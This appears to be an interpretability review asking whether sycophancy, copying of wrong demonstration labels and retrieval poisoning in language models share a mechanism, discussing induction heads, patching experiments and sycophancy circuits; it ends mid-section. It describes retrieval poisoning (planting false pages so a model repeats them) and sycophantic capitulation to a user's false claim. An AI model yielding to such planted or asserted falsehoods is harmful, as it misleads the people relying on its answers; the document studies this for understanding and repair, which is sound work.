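# Whether Sycophancy, Label Copying and Retrieval Poisoning in Language Models Share One Mechanism

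## The three behaviours and what would show a common cause

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. The text it continues, called the prompt, usually includes more than a question, such as earlier conversation, worked examples or documents from a search. A false statement in any of these sometimes causes a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Researchers call this sycophancy when the false statement is in the conversation, label copying when it is in the examples, and retrieval poisoning when it is in the documents. Whether the three have one cause is an open question. If they do, one repair might help with all of them, but it might also damage a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

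A competent model answers "Canberra" when asked only "What is the capital of Australia?" There are three ways to introduce Sydney, a plausible wrong answer, into the context.

If a user adds "I believe the answer is Sydney" and the model now answers Sydney, that is factual sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's false claim that the model would reject if asked neutrally. The definition includes the neutral comparison because a model that would answer Sydney anyway is wrong but not sycophantic. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the term also applied to flattery, emotional validation and withheld criticism. The largest group, 44 papers, dealt with open capitulation on checkable claims, which is the kind discussed here. Content-free pushback, such as "Are you sure?", can also make a model abandon a right answer, but it has no close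 counterpart in the other two behaviours because it suggests no wrong answer.

The second way uses a demonstration, which is an example input and its label placed in the prompt. For example, the prompt might open with several solved questions, including "Which city is Australia's capital?" with the answer "Sydney". Label copying is giving a new input the label attached to a similar example in the prompt, even when that label is wrong. Most work on it concerns classification rather than trivia. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) described a demonstration that complained a music player was "not worth any price" but carried the label "great", and the model labelled a very similar complaint "great" too. When they put the test input itself among the demonstrations with a wrong label, two models of that period, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, repeated the wrong label 73.9% and 81.7% of the time. The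 copying seems to depend on similarity, since it made little difference whether the labels were right when the demonstrations were picked at random.

The third case involves retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers using documents fetched from a collection and placed in its prompt. Retrieval poisoning is planting false text in that collection so that it is fetched and changes the answer. For example, an attacker might add a page stating that Australia's federal government sits in Sydney. The attack works only if the search system fetches the page and the model follows it. Only the model's tendency to follow the page could share a cause with sycophancy or label copying.

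### When following the prompt is right

A model that ignored its prompt would make none of these errors but would be nearly useless. Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, when it became Astana again. A model whose training text ended in 2021 needs a document or a user to correct it, because its parametric knowledge (what it can answer from its weights alone) is out of date. Demonstrations can also supply information that the weights lack. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models a task whose labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "bar", reshuffled for every query, so models could learn what each word meant only from the examples in the prompt. In-context updating means revising an answer because of information in the prompt, whether or not the revision is warranted.

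Shapira and colleagues judge whether an update is warranted by the support available when the model answers, not by whether the new answer is true, since the model has no access to the answer key. Suppose a model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital and a user guesses Canberra. Switching to Canberra gives the right answer, but the model has no better grounds for it than it would have for switching from Canberra to Sydney on a guess. Similarly, a model that follows a fact-checked encyclopedia on an obscure point updates reasonably even if the entry is wrong.

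By this standard, the three behaviours are not equally bad. A bare opinion offers little support for an answer. A planted passage imitates the kind of source a model ought to use, so the fault may lie more with the collection than with the model. A mislabelled demonstration is the oddest case, because the person who wrote the prompt may have meant the label as an instruction (for a quiz on common misconceptions, say), and then Sydney would be the answer they wanted. Even if the three errors share a mechanism, they would not be equally unreasonable.

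### Inside the model

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta used in much of this research. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Something must therefore have written "Sydney" into the stream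 at that position for the model to output it.

Text elsewhere in the prompt can get there only through attention heads. (The other main part of a layer, the MLP block, works on each position separately.) An attention head chooses earlier tokens to read and copies information from them to the current position, and these are two separable operations. The query-key part compares the current position with the available ones and gives each a share of attention. The output-value part fixes what the head takes from them and what it adds to the stream. For position $i$, the head adds

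$$h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to $j$, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed in training.

The formula makes a common mechanism plausible because its matrices are the same at every token position. A head that attends to "Sydney" therefore applies the same copying rule whether the word appears in a user's sentence, a demonstration or a retrieved page. Any difference between the three cases must come from the attention shares, or from context that earlier layers have added to the stream at "Sydney", such as the fact that a user said it.

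The logit lens applies the model's final conversion step to the stream at a middle layer, as though the model ended there. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used it on four-option science questions. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probability of the correct option stays near the chance level of 0.25 through layer 16 and then climbs steeply, so the answer forms about halfway through the model. The lens misses anything in the stream that is not yet in the form of an answer, so it would miss a pointer to "whichever option the user named".

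Activation patching, which replaces part of one run's internal state with that of another run, gives evidence about causes. To find out what makes a model answer Sydney, a researcher runs the plain question and saves the internal vectors, then runs the version with the planted answer and overwrites one vector, perhaps the output of a single head at the final token, with the saved copy. If Canberra comes back, that head was carrying something the wrong answer depended on. Chen and colleagues measure the result with a ratio. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of Canberra minus the logit of Sydney. Then

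$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{planted}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{planted}}}$$

In an invented example, $\Delta$ is 4 in the plain run, −2 in the planted run and 1 after patching. Recovery is then 3/6, so the patched part accounts for half of the shift.

Patching picks up only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of running "The Colosseum is in" with vectors saved from "The Louvre is in". This finds the parts that deal with the landmark, but not the parts that register that the sentence is in English. The direction of the patch also matters. If two heads each carry "Sydney" and either is enough to flip the answer, restoring one head in the planted run changes nothing because the other still flips it, so a head-by-head search misses both. Patching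 from the planted run into the plain one finds both.

Ablation, which switches off a component, and pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero, are less precise. Chen and colleagues point out that zeroing a head removes everything it does, including work unrelated to the planted text. Ablation can also understate a head's importance, because backup heads may take over when the usual head is disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda describe one case in which backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

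### Two versions of the hypothesis

According to the common-cause hypothesis, all three behaviours come from one tendency to go along with text in the prompt. The weak form is only that all three use the prompt. This is true almost by construction, because the planted "Sydney" can reach the final position only through attention. The strong form, which could easily be false, is that the same components carry the wrong answer in all three cases, so removing the components behind one behaviour would remove the other two.

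The three behaviours could also share only some of their parts, and it matters a great deal which ones. All three end with the model writing "Sydney" into the last position, and it may use the same late heads to do this whatever led up to it. Chen and colleagues found that the late heads which output a sycophantic answer largely coincide with those that output the correct one when the prompt contains no opinion. Shared parts at that stage would therefore be unsurprising, and would be little evidence of a common deference to the prompt. The strong form needs shared parts further upstream, where the planted text gets its influence, such as the opinion heads that carry a user's stated answer forward or the induction heads that continue a repeated pattern. Those parts must also be somewhat selective. If removing them left a model unable to use its prompt for anything, the "one tendency" would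 be only the general ability to read a prompt.

### Five tests

If the strong form is right, one would expect the following.

1. The same features of the prompt strengthen all three behaviours.
2. Across models, the rates of the three rise and fall together.
3. An intervention that weakens one weakens the others.
4. Separate searches for the components behind each behaviour find the same components.
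5. The three arise at the same stage of training.

**Prompt features.** Shapira and colleagues use a design that could be extended to all three behaviours. They keep the question and the wrong option fixed, choosing the wrong option that another model rates most plausible, and change only the attribution: the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, a lookup tool, or a source with a stated accuracy of 20, 50 or 90%. A full comparison would treat "Sydney" the same way, with equal plausibility and similar wording, and vary only whether it appears as an opinion, a label or a passage. Parallel results would show that the behaviours follow the same weighting rules, but not that they share a mechanism, because giving more weight to a reliable source is sensible and two mechanisms could each have learned to do it in training. A mismatch would be evidence against the strong form but would not rule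 it out, since one copying mechanism could have several different triggers.

The rates of the three behaviours could correlate across models even if their mechanisms had nothing in common, because all three depend on how confident a model is in its answer. A model that assigns a very high probability to Canberra as Australia's capital will resist Sydney whether it comes from a user, a label or a retrieved document, and an unsure model will give way to all three. Shapira and colleagues raise this problem about their own comparison, in which Claude Opus 5 yielded to users far less often than Claude Sonnet 5 and also took up fewer suggestions from credible sources. To hold initial confidence fixed, they alter a single model, with a system prompt or a direct change to its internal vectors, and see whether the two rates fall together. Even if they do, two separate mechanisms could be responding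 to the same change.

Interventions are the most direct test of the strong form, because it predicts what happens when someone removes a component. But removing a component can also impair unrelated behaviours. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied circuits, sets of components causally responsible for a behaviour, across six tasks that included addition, Boolean logic and school science. With one search method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the gap was 5.4 points. So if ablating "sycophancy heads" also reduces label copying, the heads may be ones the model needs for tasks in general. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, which suggests that ablating smaller components is safer.

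Shapira and colleagues pruned 1,000 weights chosen for their part in sycophancy. As controls, they also pruned 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices, ran standard benchmarks, and checked that the models could still learn nonsense labels from demonstrations. The last check doesn't test label copying, because the labels in those demonstrations were never wrong. A null result can also mislead, because backup heads can hide a real dependence.

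If one search picks out $n$ components for sycophancy and another picks out $n$ for label copying, the overlap between them can only be interpreted against a baseline. Shapira and colleagues provide a high and a low baseline for searches over weights. When they repeated the sycophancy search on fresh examples, it recovered about 70% of the same weights in Qwen2.5-7B and 85% in Llama-3.1-8B, which is roughly the most overlap to expect between two searches. A search based on plain factual recall had about 1% overlap with the sycophancy search.

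A given overlap is much weaker evidence of a shared mechanism when it is measured in whole heads and MLP blocks. Li and Subramani found that circuits for different tasks, located by one method, shared 56% of their combined components, while two methods looking for the circuit of the same task agreed on only 23%. The choice of method affected overlap more than the choice of task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that heads reused by different tasks often produce different outputs in each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes an automatically found circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in a known circuit but recovered none of the model's performance. Overlap is therefore best treated as a reason to run an intervention.

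**Training stage.** Models are pretrained on a very large body of text, then post-trained to act as assistants. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) treats copying from the prompt as a skill models learn in pretraining. Later training can affect how indiscriminately they copy. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), training on prompts whose examples closely resembled the target led to more blind label copying than training on contrasting examples. Finding all three behaviours in a pretrained model would be weak evidence for a common cause, because pretraining produces most of what a model can do. If one behaviour grew sharply in post-training, that would be evidence of some difference, but post-training might only be amplifying, for text from users, a tendency the model learned in pretraining for text in general.

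Sycophancy is also hard to define for a model fresh from pretraining, because the model has no user to agree with. To compare such a model with its post-trained version, Chen and colleagues had to replace the user's "I believe the answer is (B)" with the statement "The answer is (B)", which resembles a planted passage about as much as it resembles an opinion.

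## How models copy labels from demonstrations

The mechanism of label copying is the best understood of the three behaviours, because researchers knew how small language models repeat sequences before anyone studied the copying of wrong labels inside a model. The key component is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and promotes whatever followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads are responsible for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. The simplest form of induction head explains why a model repeats a label when the input is an exact repeat, but most label copying involves inputs that are only similar, which requires additional mechanisms.

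### Induction on a short sequence

Suppose a prompt consists of five words, each a single token:

> Australia Sydney France Paris Australia

The obvious continuation is "Sydney", but a single head working on the raw tokens can't produce it. At position 5, the head could find "Australia" at position 1, but the word to copy is at position 2, and nothing in the token "Sydney" shows that it came after "Australia". Two heads in different layers can produce it together.

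1. In an early layer, a previous-token head at each position attends to the position just before it and writes a copy of that token into the residual stream. The stream at position 2 now holds "Sydney" along with a mark for "comes after Australia". Position 4 holds "Paris" and a mark for "comes after France".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 compares the current token, "Australia", with these marks. Position 2 matches, so it gets nearly all the attention.
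3. The head then copies what it finds at position 2 into position 5, which raises the logit of "Sydney".

In the notation used earlier, $A_{52}$ is close to 1, so the head adds roughly $W_O W_V x_2$ to the stream at position 5. It does this whether or not Sydney is a capital, and whether or not the model has ever seen these words together. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* points out that the circuit can work on text unlike anything in training, as long as patterns early in the prompt continue later. This makes the circuit useful for learning from a prompt, but it also means that nothing in the circuit checks whether the copied text is true.

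The causal evidence is strongest in very small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that ablating induction heads impairs learning from the prompt in attention-only models, and that the mechanism becomes more complicated in larger models with MLP blocks. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined. Zeroing the strongest head significantly reduced copying in three of them but had a weak effect or none in the GPT-2 family. Zeroing the MLP block in the same layer did at least comparable damage. Even plain copying therefore seems to depend on more than the two attention heads in the standard account.

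### From identical to similar inputs

A real prompt with demonstrations defeats the simple circuit almost at once. Add some punctuation to the example:

> Australia: Sydney. France: Paris. Australia:

The current token is now a colon, and both "Sydney" and "Paris" come straight after a colon. A head that checks only one preceding token would split its attention between them. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about the word "the", which can come before many nouns. It also cites earlier work on models trained on artificial languages, whose induction heads matched stretches of up to 22 tokens.

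Matching longer stretches of text still doesn't explain the case of the two music player complaints described earlier, because they share only a few words. An attention head can match them only if earlier layers have already summarised what each review means.

Some attention heads copy by meaning. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched for them in four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They used words that a model splits into several tokens, such as "waxwing", which becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". Each test prompt contained a run of random tokens ending in such a word, then the same run again. They took a head's output at the position just before the second "waxwing" and patched it into a prompt without the repetition. If this raised the probability of the second token, "ax", the head was probably carrying the whole word and not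 just the next token, "w". To find heads that copy token by token, they ran the same test with random tokens and measured the probability of the first token instead of the second.

The two searches found largely different heads. When a model is about to repeat "windowpane", the token-level heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while the concept-level heads attend to the end of the word, where models tend to store the whole word's meaning. Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of each group with their averages over ordinary text, a gentler ablation than zeroing them. Without the concept-level heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at listing translations, synonyms and antonyms of words in the prompt, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the token-level heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. It could still copy ordinary English words after either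 ablation, because either group of heads can do this. With 32 token-level heads ablated, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated word for word. The separation was less clean in Pythia-6.9B, and in all the models it was weaker for single-token words.

These results don't transfer directly to label copying, because labels are usually short, common words. In translation, the output differs from the text the model copies, whereas in label copying the model reproduces "great" exactly and the two reviews match only loosely. The dual-route experiments show that models can copy meanings as well as tokens, but they don't show that a concept-level head picks the similar review.

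A prompt with worked translations specifies both which word to translate and what to do with it. In another experiment, Feucht and colleagues patched the concept-level heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about a different word, and Llama-2-7B produced the Chinese for "child". When they instead patched the function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, the model still translated the prompt's original word, but into a different language. The two groups overlap, since in both Llama models the head that scored highest on concept copying also scored highest as a function-vector head. Still, a model can pick up an example's content and its task through partly different heads, which matters below for telling label copying from learning.

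### The copying effect

The observation that started this line of work was made on older models, from 2021 and 2022. In the test by Lyu and colleagues described earlier, with the test input itself among the demonstrations, GPT-J's answer matched the demonstrated label 73.9% of the time when that label was wrong and 90.8% of the time when it was right. The higher figure includes a good number of matches that weren't copied, because GPT-J could classify many of these product reviews without help.

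A simple calculation separates the two. Suppose the model copies the label with probability $c$, and otherwise ignores it and answers with accuracy $a$. There are two labels, so an answer that is not right must be the wrong label. Then

$$c + (1-c)\,a = 0.908 \qquad \text{(right label)}$$

$$c + (1-c)(1-a) = 0.739 \qquad \text{(wrong label)}$$

Adding the equations gives $1 + c = 1.647$, so $c$ is about 0.65. Subtracting them gives $(1-c)(2a-1) = 0.169$, so $a$ is about 0.74. On this account, GPT-J copied the label about two times in three and otherwise classified the input itself. The same calculation for GPT-NeoX, which is about three times larger, gives about 0.76 for both $c$ and $a$, so the larger model copied more.

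Two equations in two unknowns nearly always have a solution, so finding one proves nothing. Encouragingly, GPT-J scored 73.2% on these reviews with no demonstrations, very close to the 74% that the calculation implies. But it scored 84.4% with correctly labelled demonstrations. That is arguably the fairer comparison, because the prompt in the copying test also showed the model what the task was, so the agreement with 74% may be partly luck.

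Another possibility is that the matching demonstration always adds a fixed amount to its label's score, rather than GPT-J either copying the label or not. This would change the answer when GPT-J slightly favored the other label, but not when it strongly favored it. The 26.1% of cases in which GPT-J didn't copy a wrong label would then be the reviews where it most strongly favored the right one, and the 9.2% in which it didn't copy a right label would be those where it most strongly favored the wrong one. Both accounts fit the two percentages perfectly, but only under the fixed-amount account would GPT-J copy less often when it was more confident in the other label. Sorting the reviews by GPT-J's confidence before the demonstration was added could settle which is right.

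The scoring method also calls for some caution. For these figures, Lyu and colleagues used the channel method, which places each candidate label before the review and checks which one makes the review's text more probable. If the prompt already contains "great" followed by the same review, induction will make the review's opening words more likely after "great". Some of the effect could therefore come from copying the review rather than the label. Their results with the more usual method, which scores the label given the review, suggest that copying the review doesn't explain the whole effect. With very similar sentences under random labels, GPT-J reached 65.2%. When they chose less similar sentences and replaced the labels with synonyms, so that there was no exact word to copy, it reached 78.8%.

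### False induction heads

An identical demonstration is an extreme case. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked inside models for the mechanism involved when the demonstrations are ordinary examples with consistently wrong labels. On 14 text classification datasets, they shifted every label to the next class in the list. In a toy dataset they also built, the prompt might label tomatoes, garlic and kale as "sport", and the model must then label a beet.

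GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with 40 incorrectly labeled demonstrations than with 40 correctly labeled ones. On datasets with three or more classes, it chose the shifted label in particular, rather than just any wrong label, and by the fortieth demonstration it did so twice as often as at the start.

Halawi and colleagues then used the logit lens to read off an answer after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the demonstrations had correct or wrong labels. The two accuracies diverged at what they call the critical layer. For GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14, about halfway through the model, on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones, so with wrong labels the answer at layer 16 was more accurate than the final answer on all but one dataset.

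When the demonstrations have wrong labels, a model can do better by stopping at a middle layer, because each layer adds to the residual stream. By the middle layers, the final position already holds an assessment of the new input that draws on pretraining, for instance that a review sounds negative. The demonstrations' labels influence that position in later layers, so reading the stream early leaves their influence out. To take invented numbers, if the right label leads by 2 logits at layer 16 and later heads add 3 to the shifted label, the shifted label ends up ahead by 1 and the model gives the wrong answer.

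A further test supports this explanation. Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the demonstrations for a set of film reviews. Reading the answer early was then no better than guessing, as one would expect if the middle layers rely on associations from pretraining, since pretraining doesn't connect good reviews with the letter A.

To find out which late components lower accuracy, they zeroed either all the late attention heads or all the late MLP blocks. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the 14 datasets.

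| Model | Wrong labels: full model | Wrong labels: late heads off | Wrong labels: late MLPs off | Correct labels: full model | Correct labels: late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

In GPT-J, switching off the late attention heads recovers 10 points, while switching off the MLPs recovers almost nothing, so the harm comes through attention. GPT2-XL shows a smaller effect of the same kind. GPT-NeoX shows none, even though it is larger than GPT-J and copied more in Lyu and colleagues' test. The best evidence for the mechanism therefore comes mainly from GPT-J.

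Within GPT-J, Halawi and colleagues searched for what they call false induction heads. Such a head has three properties. It attends to the labels of earlier demonstrations, it favours labels attached to inputs of the same class as the new one, and it makes those labels more likely. They measured the first two with a single score,

$$\text{PM} = \sum_{i \in \text{same}} A(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i \in \text{other}} A(x, y_i)$$

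where $A(x, y_i)$ is the attention that the new input gives to the label of demonstration $i$, $L$ is the number of possible labels, and the two sums run over demonstrations of the same class as the new input and of other classes. With three labels, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to the labels on vegetables and 0.2 to the labels on everything else, when the new input is a beet, scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the classes are balanced, a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the labels scores zero.

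High scores appear from around the critical layer onwards. Halawi and colleagues suggest that these heads need information about each example which the model has not worked out any earlier. This would make sense for the same reason that the colon was a problem above: to match a beet with a tomato, the model must first recognise both as vegetables. (The opinion heads behind sycophancy, by contrast, are early heads.)

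Zeroing the five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores on the toy dataset, about 1% of all its heads, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations, averaged over the 14 real datasets. Accuracy with correct demonstrations hardly fell. Zeroing five random heads did very little. The five heads also had the third property: on average, they raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one. The average difference for random sets of five heads was −0.04. The five heads were chosen on lists of vegetables and sports, but zeroing them also affected sentiment analysis and topic classification, which suggests a mechanism that isn't tied to a particular task.

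The name is a little misleading, though, because a head scores highly for attending to the labels of similar examples, whether or not those labels are false. Attending to them is useful when the labels are correct. Accuracy with correct labels may have held up after the ablation because GPT-J could classify many of these inputs without using the labels, rather than because the heads specialize in false ones. Reading the answer at the critical layer also helped on most datasets when every label was correct, so wrong labels don't explain all of the harm done by late layers.

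About 60% of the gap remained after the five heads were zeroed, either because other components contribute or because zeroing a head disturbs the layers after it. When only half the demonstrations had wrong labels, which is closer to what careless labeling would produce, the same ablation closed 15% of the gap on average. It slightly widened the gap on some datasets, including one of hate speech.

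### When wrong labels do little

The best-known result on demonstrations seems to contradict the idea that models copy their labels. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 model set-ups on 26 datasets, using 16 randomly chosen demonstrations. Replacing the demonstrations' labels with random ones usually lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Demonstrations with random labels were still much better than none, because they showed the model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and how to lay out an answer.

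The way false induction heads work may reconcile this with the copying effect. Suppose a head spreads its attention over eight demonstrations of the same class as the new input. If they are labelled at random with two possible labels, about four are labelled "great" and four "terrible", so the head raises the scores of both labels by similar amounts and the effects cancel out. A single demonstration that closely resembles the new input can draw most of the attention, so the effect of its label isn't cancelled. The effects also don't cancel when every label is wrong, because all eight demonstrations then have the same label. Min and colleagues found that GPT-J lost nearly 10% on classification when every label was wrong, the largest exception to their general result, and GPT-J is the model in which the heads were later found. This account would explain both results with one mechanism, but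 nobody has tested it directly in these experiments.

Random labels also do more harm than Min and colleagues found. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with larger models, more demonstrations and a finer measure, the probability a model assigns to the correct label. Random labels made models significantly worse in almost every case where they otherwise did better than guessing. With as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt, LLaMA-2-70B lost 35 percentage points of accuracy on film reviews. Kossen and colleagues point out that Min and colleagues used only 16 demonstrations and, apart from GPT-3, no model above 20 billion parameters, and that both choices hide the effect.

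Their other finding supports the opposite conclusion. They too placed the test input among the demonstrations, here in addition to ten film reviews, and averaged the results over several LLaMA and Falcon models. The labels were correct in one version, all flipped in another, and arbitrary in a third. When the prompt contained the test input once, the models sometimes failed to predict the label given there, in all three versions. They would have predicted it every time if they always looked up the matching example. When the prompt contained the test input four times, always with the same label, the models predicted that label every time.

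So a model does not simply find the nearest example and repeat its label. Kossen and colleagues regard this as sensible, since one example in a prompt might easily be a mistake while four that agree probably are not. Their finding also conflicts less with that of Lyu and colleagues than it first appears to. A copying rate of 65% is well below 100%, and both sets of results fit the idea that each matching label adds some weight to the answer, so four add more than one, but that the model's existing tendencies also affect the answer. The effect of pretraining persists as examples are added. With flipped labels, the models' predictions generally levelled off at a lower confidence than with normal labels, however many examples they saw.

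### Copying a label and learning a rule

In experiments with flipped labels, the output alone doesn't show whether a model copied a label or learned a new meaning for it. If 40 demonstrations label every vegetable "sport", a model that calls a beet a "sport" may be repeating the label of the most similar examples, or it may have inferred that "sport" means vegetable in this prompt. Scoring by the ordinary meaning of the words marks the answer wrong in both cases, but it would be hard to call the second model gullible for following the examples.

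To separate copying from rule learning, a test needs cases where the two lead to different answers. Using a task that is new to the model is not enough. Kossen and colleagues had models guess which of two co-authors of their paper had written a private message, something no training text could have taught them, and the models did better than chance. The models therefore learned from the labels in some sense, but they could have done this well by copying the label of whichever message sounded most similar.

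Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested models on addition that is off by one. The prompt contains sums such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asks for 3+3. A model that ignores the examples outputs 6, and one that follows the pattern outputs 7. In the main evaluation, the off-by-one answer to the new sum never appeared among the examples, so copying an answer could not succeed. All six models learned the pattern to some degree and did better with more examples.

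They used patching to trace the behaviour in Gemma-2 9B and found a circuit structured much like the one for ordinary induction. They describe it as working in three stages.

1. At the "=" in "1+1=", the model has already prepared the answer 2. The next token turns out to be 3. Heads that attend to the previous token register the mismatch at the position of the 3.
2. At the final "=", later heads attend back to the answers in the examples, as an induction head would. Instead of copying an answer, they bring forward the discrepancy, "one more than expected". Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads.
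3. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the model's own answer, 6, to give 7.

Replacing the outputs of six function induction heads with those from a prompt of normal sums reduced accuracy on the off-by-one task from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to normal addition with 100% accuracy. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. One function induction head promotes the number above the current one and another suppresses the number below it, but only the heads' combined output amounts to adding one. Inserting that output into a prompt that repeats digits shifts the model's prediction from 3 towards 4.

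An ordinary induction head outputs "Sydney" whatever the new input is, whereas a function induction head retrieves an operation and applies it to something the model has worked out. Shifting every label to the next class, as in the permuted prompts above, is an operation of this sort. Ye and colleagues found that the same mechanism is also used for multiple-choice questions with shifted answers. Some of what looked like label copying in the permuted prompts may therefore have been function induction, with the model finding the right class and then applying the shift. The late heads could carry either, and the accuracy figures alone can't distinguish between them.

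The most recent test, in *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), uses prompts for which the two strategies give different answers. Each prompt sets up a small invented grammar. For example, "big" adds the ending "or", "small" adds "il", "one" adds "um" and "many" adds "nak". The prompt shows three of the four combinations on made-up words, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and then asks for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". The endings change with every prompt, so the model cannot have memorised them.

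Of 17 open models, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the probability it shared with the answer that followed the definitions, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell between. Model size did not determine which models copied. Pythia-12B, released in 2023, copied, while the much smaller and more recent Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B followed the definitions. To see what controlled the answer, Yang and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to chosen words while leaving those words in the prompt. In the Pythia models that copied, blocking the ending of the closest example had about twice the effect of blocking the word "many" in the question. In models that followed the definitions, blocking "many" had several times the effect of blocking the example.

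This differs slightly from label copying, because every example in the prompt is correct and the error is applying one where it doesn't belong. The experiment does show that language models vary a great deal in how strongly the nearest example influences them, and that several recent small models resist that influence when the prompt also supplies a rule. It does not measure how often such a model would repeat a wrong label on a familiar input when the prompt supplies no rule, which was the situation when GPT-J copied two times in three.

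Individual heads explained less here than in the study by Halawi and colleagues. Disabling the heads that contributed most to the copied answer made it less likely, but the preference for copying remained, and no set of five heads accounted for most of the effect of blocking the closest example. Yang and colleagues further trained a small model, SmolLM2-360M, penalising ten such heads until they almost stopped attending to the copied ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form.

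GPT-J differed because it had already learned in pretraining that a complaint is negative, so it could give that answer without the late heads. SmolLM2 had no learned answer to "big many wug" and needed other training to be able to construct one. Suppressing label copying should therefore help most where a model has good parametric knowledge, as it does about Canberra, and least where the prompt is its only source.

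It also seems possible to weaken copying without losing the other benefits of demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained with no reward for predicting tokens that an induction circuit could have predicted. These models developed fewer and weaker induction heads and copied much less, but they could still learn from examples to give answers that were not in the prompt. If the common-cause hypothesis is right and the shared tendency is this kind of copying, a remedy would not have to make a model ignore its prompt.

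## How a user's stated opinion changes the answer

In GPT-J, wrong labels worsened the answer mostly in the late layers, after the middle layers had already produced a sensible one. A user's opinion seems to have an effect earlier. Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the opinion reaches the final token several layers before the model selects an answer, and then biases the selection.

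### Three versions of one question

Chen and colleagues took four-option questions in 15 science, medicine and engineering subjects from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, and wrote three versions of each. In their example, the correct answer is helium, option D, and hydrogen is option B. The plain prompt contains only the question and its options, and the model answers D. The deceptive prompt adds a user's statement, "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model switches to B. The label-swapped prompt contains no opinion but swaps the letters of the two options, and the model correctly answers B, which is now helium.

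The label-swapped prompt helps separate components that handle the user's opinion from those that only help the model output "B" rather than "D". Comparing just the plain and deceptive prompts would pick up both kinds. The second kind also shows up when the labels are swapped, so a component that matters only for the deceptive prompt is probably handling the opinion.

The study kept only questions that the model answered correctly without a user's opinion, and still answered correctly when the right option swapped letters or text with each of the wrong ones. For Llama, 32.8% of these questions had at least one wrong option that it would adopt when a user named it. The rest of the analysis uses only that 32.8%, with the wrong option that swayed the model most, so it describes what happens when sycophancy occurs, not how a model avoids it.

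Next, they patched the residual stream at the final token from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time. They measured the result with the recovery ratio introduced earlier, which they call the normalized logit difference. The ratio is 0 when a patch changes nothing and 1 when the patch fully restores the plain run's preference for D.

When the label-swapped run is the target, the ratio stays near zero through layer 16 and jumps at layer 17, so before layer 17 the final token holds nothing that determines which letter the model will output. When the deceptive run is the target, the ratio starts to rise at around layer 12. By then the final token already holds some trace of the opinion, and replacing that trace partly restores the right answer. The logit lens shows nothing at that depth, so the trace is not yet a preference for "B" that the model could output.

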